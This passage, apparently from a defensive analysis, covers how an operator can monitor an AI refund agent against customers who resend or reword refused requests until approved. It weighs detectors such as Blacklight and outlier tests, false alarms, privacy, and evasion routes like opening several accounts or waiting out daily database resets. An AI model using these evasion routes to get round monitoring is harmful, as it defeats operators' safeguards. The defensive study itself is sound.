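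The operator can also delay the payment instead of the answer. The best sign that retrying has worked is an approval that follows a refusal of the same request, with no new facts in between. If the operator holds these payments for a day, staff can review the whole series of requests before any money leaves, so a flag raised after the approval is still useful.

Reviewing only the repeats that end in approval takes little staff time. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests are close and 950 are clear, and that one refused customer in ten resends the request once. There would be about 96 repeats but only three approvals, which staff can check in half an hour. Reviewing all 96 repeats would take 16 hours. If customers keep resending, the number of held payments grows, but so does the evidence in each case. The reviewer should check whether the facts justify the approval, since the agent may have been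 wrong to refuse the first time.

### Honest repetition and privacy

Honest users often repeat themselves, for example when a page fails to load, a reply doesn't arrive, they notice a typo, or they don't understand a refusal. Someone writing in a second language may try again in clearer words. Nayan and colleagues point out that editing text or improving code also produces long runs of similar queries. In their tests on three collections of ordinary conversations, a simple cutoff on total similarity flagged 30 to 69% of honest queries. The outlier test flagged 0 to 6.7%, and the graph network cut the highest of these rates to 3.2%.

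An operator can avoid some false alarms without a better model. The monitor can ignore copies that arrive before the customer has seen a verdict, and treat questions about a decision separately from requests to change it. The operator should also expect customers to use shared templates. If a consumer website publishes a template letter, hundreds of strangers may send nearly the same text about different orders, and a shared database like Blacklight's would match them all. These matches are a good reason to test whether the wording wins undeserved approvals, but not to suspect the senders.

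The monitor also has to keep information about everyone's messages, including those of people who never retry. Chen and colleagues warn that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Blacklight's hashes reveal little unless the secret number leaks, but an embedding preserves much of a message's meaning, perhaps including that the customer lost a job. For refunds, the operator can avoid most of this problem by counting attempts under each order number, which catches every rewording without storing the text.

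### Several accounts or several weeks

A limit of three attempts per account stops few determined attackers in the close case. Each account has a 78.4% chance of success, so the attacker needs 1.3 accounts on average and two for a 95% chance. In the clear case, the attacker needs 17 accounts on average and 50 for a 95% chance. If the refund is worth $50, an attack on a clear case loses money on average once an account costs more than about $3 to open. Requiring a verified phone number or payment card can therefore deter attackers with clear cases, but it has little effect on those with close ones.

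Nayan and colleagues argue that spreading queries over several identities makes an attack less efficient, because the attacker has to combine what they learn from each. That is plausible when the attacker is trying to extract a system prompt, which they may have to assemble from many answers. It doesn't apply when the attacker wants a refund, because they need only one request to be approved.

Operators can try to link accounts by payment card, device or delivery address, but families and roommates often share all three. Such a link is too weak to justify a refusal, but it can reasonably trigger a delay or a review so that staff can check whether the accounts are pursuing the same refund. Operators don't need these links if they count requests by order number.

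Attackers can also wait for the defense to clear its record of past queries. Blacklight suggests clearing its database every day or two, and AdvGuard gives the example of a reset every 24 hours. Resets weaken the defense little in image recognition, where an attack that needs 14,700 queries would take 40 years at one query a day. But at the same pace, the close refund takes two or three days. The clear one takes 50 days on average, and an attacker who can keep asking for 30 days has a 45% chance of getting it. The operator therefore has to keep the count of attempts, like a decision record, for as long as a refund is possible, even if it deletes the messages themselves much sooner.
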